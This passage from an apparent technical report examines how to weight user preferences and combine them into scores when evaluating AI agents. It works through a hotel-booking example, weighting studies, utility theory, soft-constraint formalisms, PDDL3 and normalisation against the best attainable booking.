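A ratio of 3 nearly reproduces the traveller's weights. With a ratio of 2, agent A still wins, but agent B stays just ahead of agent C. The model's answers only rank the preferences, so the evaluator has to decide how strong each one is.

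The model's importance ratings are also based on the wording of the criteria, which the British guide warns against. The objection is weaker here because Yang and colleagues score each criterion as met or unmet, so the swing is always from unmet to met, and the wording describes it. The objection applies in full to a criterion like "cheap" scored on a sliding scale, because the wording doesn't specify the swing.

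The last source is people's choices. If the traveller picks agent A's hotel over agent B's, then quiet must weigh more than the station and the gym together. The choice reveals nothing about the weight of price, because both hotels are cheap. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, fit weights to many such choices. Their benchmark covers 69 kinds of writing for online shops, such as product descriptions and replies to customers. Three judge models score each text from 0 to 10 on the relevant ones of 37 abilities (code checks some of them), and people who work in retail pick the better of two texts. The researchers then look for the non-negative weights that minimise

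sum over all pairs of max(0, 1 − weighted score difference)²

where the difference is the preferred text's score minus the other's. A pair adds nothing if the preferred text leads by at least 1, and more the further it falls short. Liang and colleagues fit one set of weights to all tasks, then one for each category and one for each task, with a penalty for moving away from the broader set. A task with few recorded choices therefore keeps weights close to the shared ones.

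### Dawes's case for equal weights

There is an old argument that choosing weights carefully is not worth the trouble. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared fitted weights with equal ones for predicting outcomes such as students' grades. In one case, he used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. Predictions using weights fitted to half the students had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could compare those for only 23 students.

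Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four comparisons for which Dawes gives both figures. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says they need 15 to 20 observations per predictor. His own cases fit this rule fairly well. Fitted weights did better on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, and worse on the first-year grades of 90 students described by 10 variables. Fitting weights for a single traveller with four wishes would therefore take 60 to 80 observations, far more than anyone could collect from one person's hotel bookings.

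Dawes's other reason is that the exact weights often make little difference. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although they disagree about which variable matters more. With a correlation of r between X and Y, the figure becomes

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

For r = 0.5, the correlation between the two scores is 0.93, so they give almost the same ranking. The correlation drops to 0.50 for r = −0.5 and to zero for r = −0.8. Dawes limits the claim to predictors that are not negatively correlated.

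Conflicting preferences tend to be negatively correlated across the available options. A town's quiet hotels may all be far from its station, whereas students with good grades may also have good test scores. Across the three hotels in the example, the correlation between quiet and closeness to the station is −0.97, which is why changing the weights can reverse the ranking.

Stillwell and Edwards showed that the importance of weights also depends on which options are compared. If an analyst first removes every option that another matches or beats on all criteria, the remaining options no longer meet the conditions under which equal weights work well, and the result becomes sensitive to the weights. Options that are poor on all criteria make the weights look unimportant because they rank at the bottom under any weights. This suggests that weights will matter more as agents improve and stop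 returning hotels that are worse in every way, because the remaining differences will be trade-offs.

One of Dawes's examples illustrates the limit. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the public argued over its dangers. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that was both more effective and less harmful than the one in use. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not inferior to some other bullet and that any weighting would have picked one of the eight, but the weights still determined which one was picked.

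### Conflicting results from 2026

Four studies from 2026 compare weighting methods by how often the result with the higher checklist score, out of two, matches a reference preference, usually a person's. The effect of the weighting method on this agreement ranges from almost none to more than six percentage points.

The smallest effect comes from Yuanbao, the AI search engine of the Chinese company Tencent. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, used rubrics to score sets of documents and compared the results with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of sets. The full rubric agreed with people on 79.3% of pairs, and replacing its weights with equal ones reduced this to 79.0%. Removing the negative criteria reduced it to 72.8%. Lu and colleagues count the weights among the effective components, but 0.3 points is a net difference of six pairs out of 2,000, which could easily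 be chance. (Of the roughly 21% of pairs on which the rubric and people disagreed, nearly half were cases of partial satisfaction.)

In the Yuanbao result, leaving out a whole group of criteria did far more damage than weighting the listed ones equally. Dawes similarly thought that the main skill in prediction was choosing the right variables. Weights can still matter, though, because removing a criterion amounts to setting its weight to zero.

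Liang and colleagues found the largest effect. On requests not used for fitting, equal weights matched people's choices on 82.52% of pairs, one shared set of fitted weights on 85.15%, category weights on 87.09% and task weights on 88.96%. The shared weights account for less than half of the total gain of 6.44 points. On kinds of task from which the researchers had used no choices, shared weights gained only 2.05 points. The 88.96% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same held-out requests to choose how strongly to tie the task weights to the shared ones.

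Yang and colleagues' results fall in between. Weights derived from pairwise comparisons of criteria beat equal weights on all six of their benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. When a model assigned the weights directly, the gain was less than one point on four benchmarks, and accuracy fell on the other two. In one case they describe, equal weights rank an answer that names the wrong capital of France above one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

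Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *From Structure to Validity* that more elaborate weighting brings no consistent gain. They tried grouping the criteria in a tree, adding a weighting method from earlier work, and doing both, with results from 1.67 points worse to 0.27 points better than their plain list. But the plain list already had importance weights from 1 to 5, guessed by a model, so the experiment did not test equal weights. Yang and colleagues did test equal weights, and the same earlier method, which gives less weight to criteria that tend to be met together, beat them on all six benchmarks. The two findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from having any reasonable weights.

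The source of the weights explains part of the remaining spread. In the Yuanbao study, a model wrote both the criteria and the weights, and the small effect is in line with Yang and colleagues' results for numbers a model assigns directly. Comparing criteria in pairs did better, and fitting weights to people's choices on the same task did best. The studies used different data, so this ordering is only suggestive.

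Whether weights matter also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. Weights can change the verdict only when the two scores are close enough. A well-written answer is often better than a poor one on nearly every criterion, and then equal weights pick it too. Liang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed, which removes disagreements that no weights could fix and leaves more room for a measurable gain. None of the four studies built its pairs around conflicting wishes, where the formula above suggests that the weights should matter most.

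Fitted weights also reflect the priorities of the people who made the choices. EcomWriteBench's weights come from retail professionals, and shoppers might weigh the same abilities differently. In the hotel example, the average traveller may care less about noise than this traveller does.

### Equal weights without equal influence

Even an evaluator who wants every criterion to count equally may not get that by setting equal weights. Dawes makes the point about unscaled data: it would be nonsense to add test scores in the hundreds to grade averages below 4. Judge models cause a less visible version of the problem. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, use a common kind of score, which measures how much more probable the judge model finds "yes" than "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. They write the score for criterion k as

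score = aₖ + gₖ × (1 if met, 0 if not) + error

Here aₖ is the average score of responses that miss the criterion, and gₖ, the gain, is how much higher the average is for responses that meet it. The more confident the judge is about a criterion, the larger the gain. When the evaluator multiplies the score by a weight wₖ, meeting the criterion adds wₖ × gₖ on average. A weight of 5 on a criterion with a gain of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a criterion with a gain of 1.

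For two responses i and j with equal weights on K criteria, the aₖ terms cancel, and the difference between their scores splits into three parts:

- the base signal, which is the average gain times the number of extra criteria that i meets, divided by K
- the imbalance, which adds up how far the gain exceeds the average on criteria that only i meets, subtracts the same sum for criteria that only j meets, and divides by K
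- the difference between the average errors

Suppose we compare agents A and B with equal weights on the four wishes, and the judge has a gain of 1 for quiet and price but only 0.3 for the station and the gym. The average gain is 0.65. Agent B's hotel meets three wishes and agent A's meets two, so the base signal is 0.65 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.16 in agent B's favour. But the wishes that only agent B's hotel meets are the station and the gym, which have low gains, while only agent A's hotel meets quiet, which has a high gain. The imbalance is therefore (−0.35 − 0.35 − 0.35) ÷ 4 = −0.26. Agent B scores 0.10 lower than agent A, even though the judge tends to score each wish higher when the hotel meets it.

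Fan and colleagues measured this on a dataset that records whether each response meets each criterion, with the small model Mistral-7B as the judge. The scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the response that met more criteria, but only 86.44% when it worked against that response.

The researchers used the true labels to correct the scores, subtracting aₖ and dividing by gₖ so that every criterion had a gain of 1. This made the rankings worse in five of six comparisons. With the raw scores, the share of groups of responses in a completely correct order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another. Dividing by a gain of 0.3 also makes errors more than three times as large, so the criteria to which the judge's scores respond least add the most noise.

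Fan and colleagues got better results with a gentler fix. They find the typical low and high scores within each group of responses and cut off anything beyond them, so that no single criterion can dominate. This raised the 75.30% to 77.22%. Switching to a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.89% without any correction.

They also compared equal weights with the benchmark's official importance weights and with weights learned by a small network. The official weights improved the ranking in four of ten settings, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because the "right" order in these tests is the number of criteria met, which treats all criteria as equally important. The learned weights helped in nine of the ten settings. Since no criterion was more important than another, they must have been correcting for the judge's errors.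 The weights in EcomWriteBench may partly do this too. A low weight there could mean that people care little about an ability or that the judge models score it badly, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

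## How should many degrees of satisfaction be combined into one number?

An evaluator with perfect weights still needs a combination rule, the formula that turns several degrees of satisfaction into one number. This report has so far used a weighted sum, which ranks agent A first with the traveller's weights. Several other established rules rank agent C first with the same weights and degrees.

### When adding is justified

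A weighted sum has the form

U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the degree of satisfaction on wish i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, the economist Debreu (1959) made exact the condition mentioned under swing weighting, that the trade-off between two wishes must not depend on a third.

The condition is called preferential independence. A group of wishes, such as price and distance from the station, is preferentially independent if the user's ranking of the possible combinations within it stays the same whatever levels the other wishes are fixed at. If the traveller would pay €20 more to be ten minutes nearer the station when the hotel is quiet and has a gym, they must also be willing to pay it when the hotel is noisy and has no gym.

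Suppose every group of wishes passes this test, at least three of the wishes matter to the user, and the preferences are continuous (a tiny change in a result never causes a jump in how good it is). Debreu's theorem then guarantees a function uᵢ for each wish such that one result is at least as good as another exactly when its total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, is at least as high. With only two wishes, the theorem needs a further condition. Because the functions can be curved, the theorem justifies adding degrees of satisfaction only if the evaluator has already built the right curve into each scale.

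*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls preferential independence a strong condition that does not always hold in practice. It fails most clearly when satisfying either of two wishes is worth little without satisfying the other.

### Wishes that need each other

Suppose a different traveller has to work in the evenings and would like a desk and fast wifi. Either is nearly useless to them without the other, so a room with neither is worth 0, a room with only one is worth 0.1, and a room with both is worth 1. A weighted sum can't reproduce these numbers. With weights of 0.1 each, a room with both scores 0.2 instead of 1, and with weights of 0.5 each, a room with only one scores 0.5 instead of 0.1.

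The failure also appears in how much this traveller would pay for wifi. If being able to work is worth €40 a night, they would pay €4 for wifi in a room without a desk and €36 in a room with one. The trade-off between wifi and price therefore depends on the desk, which violates preferential independence.

A product term fixes the problem for the two wishes:

U = k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)s₁s₂

Here k₁ is the utility of a result that fully meets only the first wish, and k₂ is the utility of one that fully meets only the second. If both are 0.1, the product term has a coefficient of 0.8, and a room with both a desk and wifi scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1. The coefficient can also be negative. A runner who wants a gym or a park nearby, and would be 0.8 satisfied with either one alone, has k₁ = k₂ = 0.8 and a coefficient of −0.6, because the second adds little once the runner has the first.

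Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derives this form from a condition about gambles. One wish is utility independent of another if the user's preferences between gambles on the first do not depend on the level of the second. Write U(a, b) for the utility of wifi level a with desk level b, and set U(0, 0) = 0. If wifi is utility independent of the desk, then changing the desk can only stretch and shift the utility curve for wifi:

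U(a, b) = f(b) × U(a, 0) + U(0, b)

If the desk is also utility independent of wifi, the same holds the other way round:

U(a, b) = g(a) × U(0, b) + U(a, 0)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

(f(b) − 1) ÷ U(0, b) = (g(a) − 1) ÷ U(a, 0)

The left side depends only on the desk and the right side only on the wifi, so both must equal some constant K. Substituting this back gives

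U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b) + K × U(a, 0) × U(0, b)

For the desk and wifi, 1 = 0.1 + 0.1 + K × 0.01, so K = 80. A weighted sum is the special case K = 0.

### The multiplicative form

For three or more wishes, Keeney (1975) gives the general result in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. Under the conditions below, utility is either a weighted sum or has the multiplicative form

1 + K × U = (1 + K k₁s₁) × (1 + K k₂s₂) × … × (1 + K kₙsₙ)

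where the degrees sᵢ measure utility on each single wish, and K is the value other than zero (and greater than −1) that makes U equal 1 when every wish is fully met. An evaluator finds each kᵢ with a gamble. For quiet, the traveller compares a hotel that is perfectly quiet but worst on everything else with a lottery that gives a perfect hotel with probability p and the worst possible hotel otherwise. The p at which they don't mind which they get is k for quiet. If the constants for all the wishes add up to 1, the weighted sum is correct. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the wishes reinforce each other. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative and the wishes partly replace each other.

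Swing weighting assumes the additive form without this check. It divides the points by their total, so the weights add up to 1 whatever the traveller's answers were.

The difference can change which agent wins in the hotel example. Suppose the gambles give constants of 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, which are proportional to the traveller's weights but add up to 0.5. K is then about 4.5, and agent A's lead over agent C shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.003. With constants of 0.2, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, agent C wins by 0.43 to 0.40. The more the wishes reinforce each other, the better a hotel that partly meets all of them scores against one that fully meets two.

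The conditions are fairly easy to check. According to Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, there are as many of them as there are wishes. For the hotel, that makes four:

- The trade-off between quiet and the station does not depend on the price or the gym.
- The trade-off between quiet and the price does not depend on the station or the gym.
- The trade-off between quiet and the gym does not depend on the station or the price.
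- Preferences between gambles on quiet do not depend on the other three wishes.

Three of these are cases of preferential independence, so the multiplicative form still requires that condition. It drops the weighted sum's stronger assumption about risk, which is that only the chance of meeting each wish separately matters. For example, one coin toss could decide between a room with both a desk and wifi and a room with neither, while another decides between a room with only a desk and a room with only wifi. Each wish has a 50% chance in both tosses, so a weighted sum must rate them equally. The traveller who needs to work would rate them 0.5 and 0.1. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) makes the same point with health and wealth.

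Once price is included, the multiplicative form can't represent this traveller's preferences either, because the trade-off between wifi and price depends on the desk. The more general multilinear form can, because it adds a separate constant for each combination of wishes. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) notes that the number of constants grows exponentially. For ten wishes it is about a thousand. A simpler solution is to merge wifi and desk into one wish, "can work in the room", score that with the product term, and put the result into an ordinary weighted sum.

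### Other combination rules

Evaluators can also use rules that treat trade-offs differently. The table shows six of them applied to the three hotels, with weights of 0.5 for quiet, 0.2 each for the station and the price, and 0.1 for the gym.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | C, then A and B tied |
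| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | C, then A and B tied |
| Leximin (degrees sorted from the lowest) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | C, B, A |
| Distance from the ideal point (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.40 | C, A, B |
| Strict priority (quiet decides) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | A, C, B |

The weighted sum assumes that preferences trade off at a constant rate. A loss of 0.2 on quiet lowers the score by 0.1 points, and a gain of 0.5 on the station offsets this whether the hotel is otherwise excellent or terrible.

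The weighted geometric mean multiplies the degrees after raising each to the power of its weight:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

A weighted product trades off percentage changes in the degrees of satisfaction. Halving the degree for quiet multiplies the score by 0.5^0.5, or 0.71, and halving the degree for the station multiplies it by 0.5^0.2, or 0.87. The lower a degree already is, the more a further loss of the same size reduces the score. If any degree is zero, the whole score is zero, even if that wish has a tiny weight. A hotel that is perfectly quiet, cheap and next to the station but has no gym scores 0, so the rule turns "a gym would be nice" into a hard constraint.

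The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on where each scale's zero is set. An evaluator might give agent A's hotel 0.2 instead of 0 for both the station and the gym, because the station is a twenty-minute walk away and there is a park for exercise. The hotel's geometric mean would then rise from 0 to 0.62, and agent A would overtake agent C.

The minimum takes the lowest degree as the score and allows no compensation. A hotel with no gym can't improve its score by being quieter, cheaper or closer. In *Semiring-based soft constraints*, Bistarelli and Rossi call this the "drowning effect", because the worst level drowns all the others.

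Leximin fixes this. It sorts each result's degrees from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. Agents A and B have the same lowest degree, but B's next-lowest is 1 and A's is 0, so B comes second. This version ignores the weights, so it places the noisy hotel above the quiet one even though the traveller wants quiet most.

Distance from an ideal point measures how far a result falls short of fully meeting every wish:

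d = (w₁(1 − s₁)^p + … + wₙ(1 − sₙ)^p)^(1/p)

The table uses p = 2, the formula for ordinary straight-line distance with weights added. One complete failure then counts for more than several small shortfalls with the same total. With p = 1, the distance is 1 minus the weighted sum, so agent A wins. Agent C wins once p exceeds about 1.3. The result also depends on where the weights are applied. If the evaluator multiplies each shortfall by its weight before squaring, agent A wins narrowly, with a distance of 0.224 to agent C's 0.233.

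Under strict priority, lower-ranked wishes only break ties, so no gain on them can make up for any loss on a higher-ranked one. If quiet ranks first, a hotel that scores 1 for quiet and 0 on everything else beats one that scores 0.99 for quiet and 1 on everything else. When there are four wishes and each is either met or unmet, a weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 produces the same ranking, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it. If quiet is measured on a continuous scale, no weights can reproduce strict priority, because a small enough difference in quiet always adds less to the sum than a gym does.

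Three of these rules rank results by a sum, while the minimum does not. The plain weighted sum adds the scores themselves. The logarithm of the geometric mean is w₁ log s₁ + … + wₙ log sₙ, a weighted sum on a scale that falls more and more steeply as a score approaches zero. The distance with p = 2 ranks results by a sum of squared shortfalls. Choosing among these three means deciding how much worse a complete miss is than a partial one.

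### Compromises that no weights can put first

Suppose there are only two wishes, and the available results are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). In a weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w, they score w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise, (0.4, 0.4), never comes first.

The compromise is not inherently a bad choice, and a person who dislikes extremes might well pick it. The minimum and the geometric mean both rank it highest. An evaluator who uses a weighted sum of these degrees would mark that person's favourite as a mistake, whatever the weights.

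Agent C could also lose under any weights. If its hotel had a degree of 0.4 on every wish, it would always score 0.4. Agents A and B fully meet all four wishes between them, so their scores always add up to at least 1, and at least one of them scores 0.5 or more. Agent C's actual hotel scores 0.6 and can come first, but only if quiet has more than 40% of the weight, and quiet and price together have less than 60%.

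A weighted sum can still favor the compromise if the scale is curved. If the evaluator takes the square root of each degree before adding, 0.4 becomes 0.63, and the compromise wins whenever w is between 0.37 and 0.63. So a person who prefers the compromise may still have additive preferences, and their choice shows only that a linear scale is wrong for them.

### Pareto dominance

One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every wish and better on at least one. ChinaTravel bases its rule for comparing two plans on this idea.

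If one result dominates another, any rule whose score rises with each degree ranks it higher, because raising the dominated result's degrees to match the other's raises the score. This holds for the weighted sum with positive weights, the distance rule and leximin, and for strict priority if its list includes every wish. The minimum may stay the same when a result improves. If agent A's hotel opened a gym, the new version would dominate the old one, but both would score 0 because the station is still twenty minutes away. The geometric mean has the same problem when any degree is zero.

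Dominance becomes rarer as the number of wishes grows. If two hotels' degrees of satisfaction on n wishes were independent random numbers, the chance that one hotel dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two wishes, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. Dominance is even rarer when the wishes conflict.

### Soft constraints in AI planning

AI researchers had to write such rules down long before language models, because a planning program needs a criterion for choosing a plan. By the mid-1990s, they had a separate theory for each rule. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997) unified these theories in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*. A semiring is a set of levels with two operations. The operation × combines the levels of two constraints, and + picks the better of two levels. (If the levels are only partly ordered, + gives the lowest level that is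 at least as good as both.) A programmer can change the combination rule by changing the operations, without building a new theory.

*Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) lists the main cases. The last column shows each case applied to hotels A, B and C, in that order, with the four wishes as the constraints.

| Kind of constraint | Possible levels | How two levels combine | Hotels |
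|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 or 1 | 1 only if both are 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | minimum | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Probabilistic | 0 to 1 | product | 0, 0, 0.13 |
| Weighted | costs, written as negative numbers | sum | −3, −5, −4 |

The classical version rejects all three hotels. The weighted version subtracts each wish's weight times its shortfall, so agent A loses 2 points for the station and 1 for the gym. Subtracting these losses from 10 gives the same score as the weighted sum.

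In a semiring of this kind, a result starts at the best level, and adding a constraint can only lower that level or leave it unchanged. A result that reaches the worst level stays there, whatever other constraints it satisfies. For weighted constraints, the worst level is minus infinity, so a smoking room can score minus infinity while a missing gym scores −1. On the fuzzy scale, the worst level is 0, and an evaluator who rates a missing gym at 0 makes it as bad as a smoking room.

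The algebra also shows which rules avoid double counting. The minimum of a level and itself is the same level, so a duplicate criterion makes no difference. This mattered to the researchers because programs solve constraint problems faster if they work out what a few constraints jointly imply and add it to the list. The addition repeats what was already there, which is harmless with the minimum, but a sum penalizes the same fault again. *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, a retrospective by Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues, explains the eventual solution, which is to subtract a penalty from one constraint whenever that penalty is added to another.

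The framework also allows mixed rules. One rule in the 1999 paper ranks results by their minimum and breaks ties with a sum. If the traveller's weighted sum breaks ties between the hotels, the ranking is C, A, B, whereas leximin gave C, B, A. Another rule compares results on each of several criteria separately, which again uses Pareto dominance and usually leaves a set of best results instead of a single winner.

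### Preferences in PDDL3

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the language in which the International Planning Competition states its problems. Gerevini and Long (2006) describe its third version in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. A valid plan must achieve the ordinary goals but may ignore any goal labelled as a preference. The expression "is-violated" counts the unmet preferences with a given name, and a metric at the end of the problem puts a price on each. The hotel request might look like this, if the rest of the problem defines the conditions in brackets:

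```
(:goal (and
   (right-dates) (room-for-two) (non-smoking)
   (preference fairly-quiet (side-street-or-courtyard))
   (preference very-quiet   (courtyard))
   (preference station      (within-ten-minutes))
   (preference price        (cheap))
   (preference gym          (full-gym))))

(:metric minimize
   (+ (* 3 (is-violated fairly-quiet))
      (* 2 (is-violated very-quiet))
      (* 2 (is-violated station))
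      (* 2 (is-violated price))
      (* 1 (is-violated gym))))
```

The first line of the goal holds the hard constraints. PDDL3 does not record degrees of satisfaction, so the goal expresses quiet as two preferences. A courtyard room violates neither, a side-street room has a penalty of 2, and a room above a nightclub has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. Gerevini and Long do the same in a shopping problem, where storing the top level of a product has no penalty, storing the next three levels down has penalties of 8, 10 and 12, and storing none has a penalty of 30.

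With this metric, agent A's hotel gets a penalty of 3, agent B's 5 and agent C's 7. Agent C comes last because only quiet has an intermediate step, and agent C's hotel narrowly misses the other three conditions. If every condition had a step worth 60% of its weight, agent C's penalty would be 4 and it would move up to second place.

Small differences in wording can change the weights. Suppose five tourists want to visit Paris and three don't get there. The violation count is 1 if the author writes a single preference that all tourists visit Paris, but 3 if the author writes a separate preference for each tourist under a shared name. Preferences without a name automatically have a weight of 1, as Gerevini and Long (2005) explain in the original specification, *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*. An author who doesn't think about weights therefore gives these preferences equal weight.

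PDDL3 can also express strict priority. The difficulty is that a plan's duration has no upper limit, so a large enough saving in time could outweigh any fixed penalty. Gerevini and Long's answer is to minimise

(1 if the plan violates C, otherwise 0) + (1 − 1 ÷ total time)

The second part stays below 1 however long the plan takes, so a faster plan cannot make up for violating C. This requires every plan to take at least one unit of time, because the second part is negative for shorter plans. They chose numerical penalties over a ranking of preferences partly because a competition needs an unambiguous way to rank plans, and they concede that finding weights that give the intended balance can be hard.

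### Do people have stable exchange rates?

All the weighted rules assume that the traveller has an exchange rate between noise and walking time, but the traveller may not have one. People adjust their weights too little when the range of options changes, and the diners in Zhang and colleagues' example couldn't say in advance how much lower a rating they would accept. If people's answers depend on how they are asked, the weights partly reflect the method of asking. Bistarelli and Rossi go further and allow some levels to be incomparable because of what they stand for. An evaluator who takes that view about noise and walking can rank results only by dominance, and has to leave the three hotels unranked.

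Decision analysts accept part of this. In his 1975 survey, Keeney calls putting numbers on preferences the weakest link in the method. But the traveller has to book something, and choosing agent A's hotel means giving up the station and the gym whether or not anyone writes down an exchange rate. Keeney defends the numbers on the grounds that people find it very hard to weigh many objectives and uncertainties consistently in their heads. An analyst can ask about two wishes at a time and go back to the person if the answers contradict each other. *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (Keeney, 1975) includes a dialogue of this kind, which ends in a utility function over eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated. On this view, whether the person stands by the exchange rate after the interview matters more than whether it existed beforehand.

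Some evidence suggests that the method can work. Keeney's survey describes a study of 20 US Air Force pilots who judged how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a utility function for each pilot, then had the pilot choose one situation from each of 40 pairs and compared the choices with the function's predictions. They found the match satisfactory, though Keeney does not give a rate of agreement. He also reports building a reasonable utility function for a hospital nurse who ordered blood and had no scientific training. But these people were judging trade-offs from their daily work, and a traveller choosing a hotel in an unfamiliar town has much less experience to draw on.

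An evaluator also doesn't always need an exact rate. The weighted sum ranks the hotels in the same order whenever quiet has more than 40% of the weight and the rest is divided as before, so "about half" is a precise enough answer from the traveller. Keeney recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis as a final step, varying the numbers in the utility function. In the hotel example, the rule should be varied too, because agent C wins under the distance rule even when the weights are exact. Asking the traveller to choose directly between agent A's hotel and agent C's would test the weights and the rule together.

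## How should an agent be scored when its user's preferences cannot all be met?

With the traveller's weights, agent A's hotel has a utility of 0.70. That is the best any agent could have done if no hotel in town scores higher, but it is a mediocre choice if the town has a perfect hotel. An evaluator can't judge the choice without knowing which other hotels were available.

Suppose the town has another hotel, D, which all three agents overlooked. It is quiet and cheap and has a gym, but it is as far from the station as agent A's hotel. Its degrees of satisfaction are (1, 0, 1, 1), so its utility is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.80. If no other hotel that meets the hard constraints scores higher, hotel D is the best attainable result. Agent A falls 0.30 short of a perfect score, but 0.20 of that was unavoidable, so the agent is at fault only for the 0.10 it lost by choosing a hotel without a gym.

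### Three corrections

An evaluator who knows the available options can put a raw score in context with any of these formulas:

share of the best = U(chosen) ÷ U(best)

position = (U(chosen) − U(worst)) ÷ (U(best) − U(worst))

percentile = acceptable options at least as good as the chosen one ÷ all acceptable options

An acceptable option is one that meets every hard constraint, and "worst" means the worst acceptable option. A lower percentile is better. If the four hotels are the only acceptable ones in town, they score as follows:

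| Hotel | Utility | Share of the best | Position | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | top 25% |
| Agent A's | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.67 | top 50% |
| Agent C's | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 | top 75% |
| Agent B's | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 | top 100% |

Each correction depends on the bad options available, which have little to do with the agent. The position depends on the worst option. If a fifth hotel opens that is noisy, distant and expensive and has no gym, its utility is 0, and agent B's position rises from 0 to 0.625 even though its booking is the same. The percentile depends on how many bad options there are, so the new hotel also moves agent A from the top 50% to the top 40%.

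The share of the best depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If every wish has a floor of 0.5, agent A's utility becomes 0.85 and hotel D's 0.90, and agent A's share rises from 0.875 to 0.94. Agent A's position stays at 0.67, because moving or stretching the whole scale doesn't change it. The share also makes no sense when the best utility is zero or negative, which can happen with checklists that subtract points.

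### When the correction changes the ranking

Suppose agents X and Y each do the same two tasks. The best attainable utility is 0.8 on one and 1.0 on the other.

| Score | Task with a best of 0.8 | Task with a best of 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, raw | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Agent Y, raw | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Agent X, share of the best | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Agent Y, share of the best | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.835 |

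Agent Y has the higher raw average, but the correction puts agent X ahead. Dividing by 0.8, the best attainable utility on the harder task, increases agent X's lead there from 0.20 to 0.25, which is enough to outweigh agent Y's lead of 0.22 on the other task. If the best attainable utility were 0.4, the division would multiply any difference by 2.5. The correction therefore gives more weight to tasks on which users could get little of what they wanted.

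An evaluator who doesn't want this can subtract instead of dividing. The shortfall, U(best) − U(chosen), averages 0.15 for agent X and 0.14 for agent Y, so agent Y stays ahead. Subtracting always keeps the ranking given by raw averages when the agents do the same tasks, because the best attainable utility is the same for both and cancels out. Raw averages are therefore fine for ranking agents on a shared set of tasks, provided that 0.1 of utility matters equally to every user. They mislead when someone reads them as a measure of how well an agent did, or uses them to compare agents that did different tasks.

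### Searching every possible booking

To apply any of these corrections, an evaluator must find the best attainable result. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, do this by brute force for 281 trips to US national parks, using a database with more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. A program turns each hard constraint into a database filter, lists every combination of bookings that passes, and computes the utility of each. The evaluators then look up the agent's final itinerary in this list.

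Some of the users want to optimise one quantity, usually the price. Others have a wish list and want as many items on it as possible. One user planning a business retreat at Grand Teton has eight wishes, including a gym, a spa, an airport shuttle and a fridge in the room. Of the 103 packages that meet the hard constraints, the best satisfies six wishes. A plain checklist would give this package 0.75, the same score as a careless choice that satisfied six wishes when all eight were possible. An agent that chose a package satisfying five would score 0.63 on the checklist, but 0.83 relative to the best available package.

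Qin and colleagues report two rates. The feasibility rate (also called the acceptable rate) is the share of tasks on which the agent's itinerary meets every hard constraint. The optimality rate is the share on which the itinerary is also among the best 5%, 10% or 20% of feasible itineraries. Commercial models had feasibility rates of 70% to 90%, but optimality rates of 20% to 60%.

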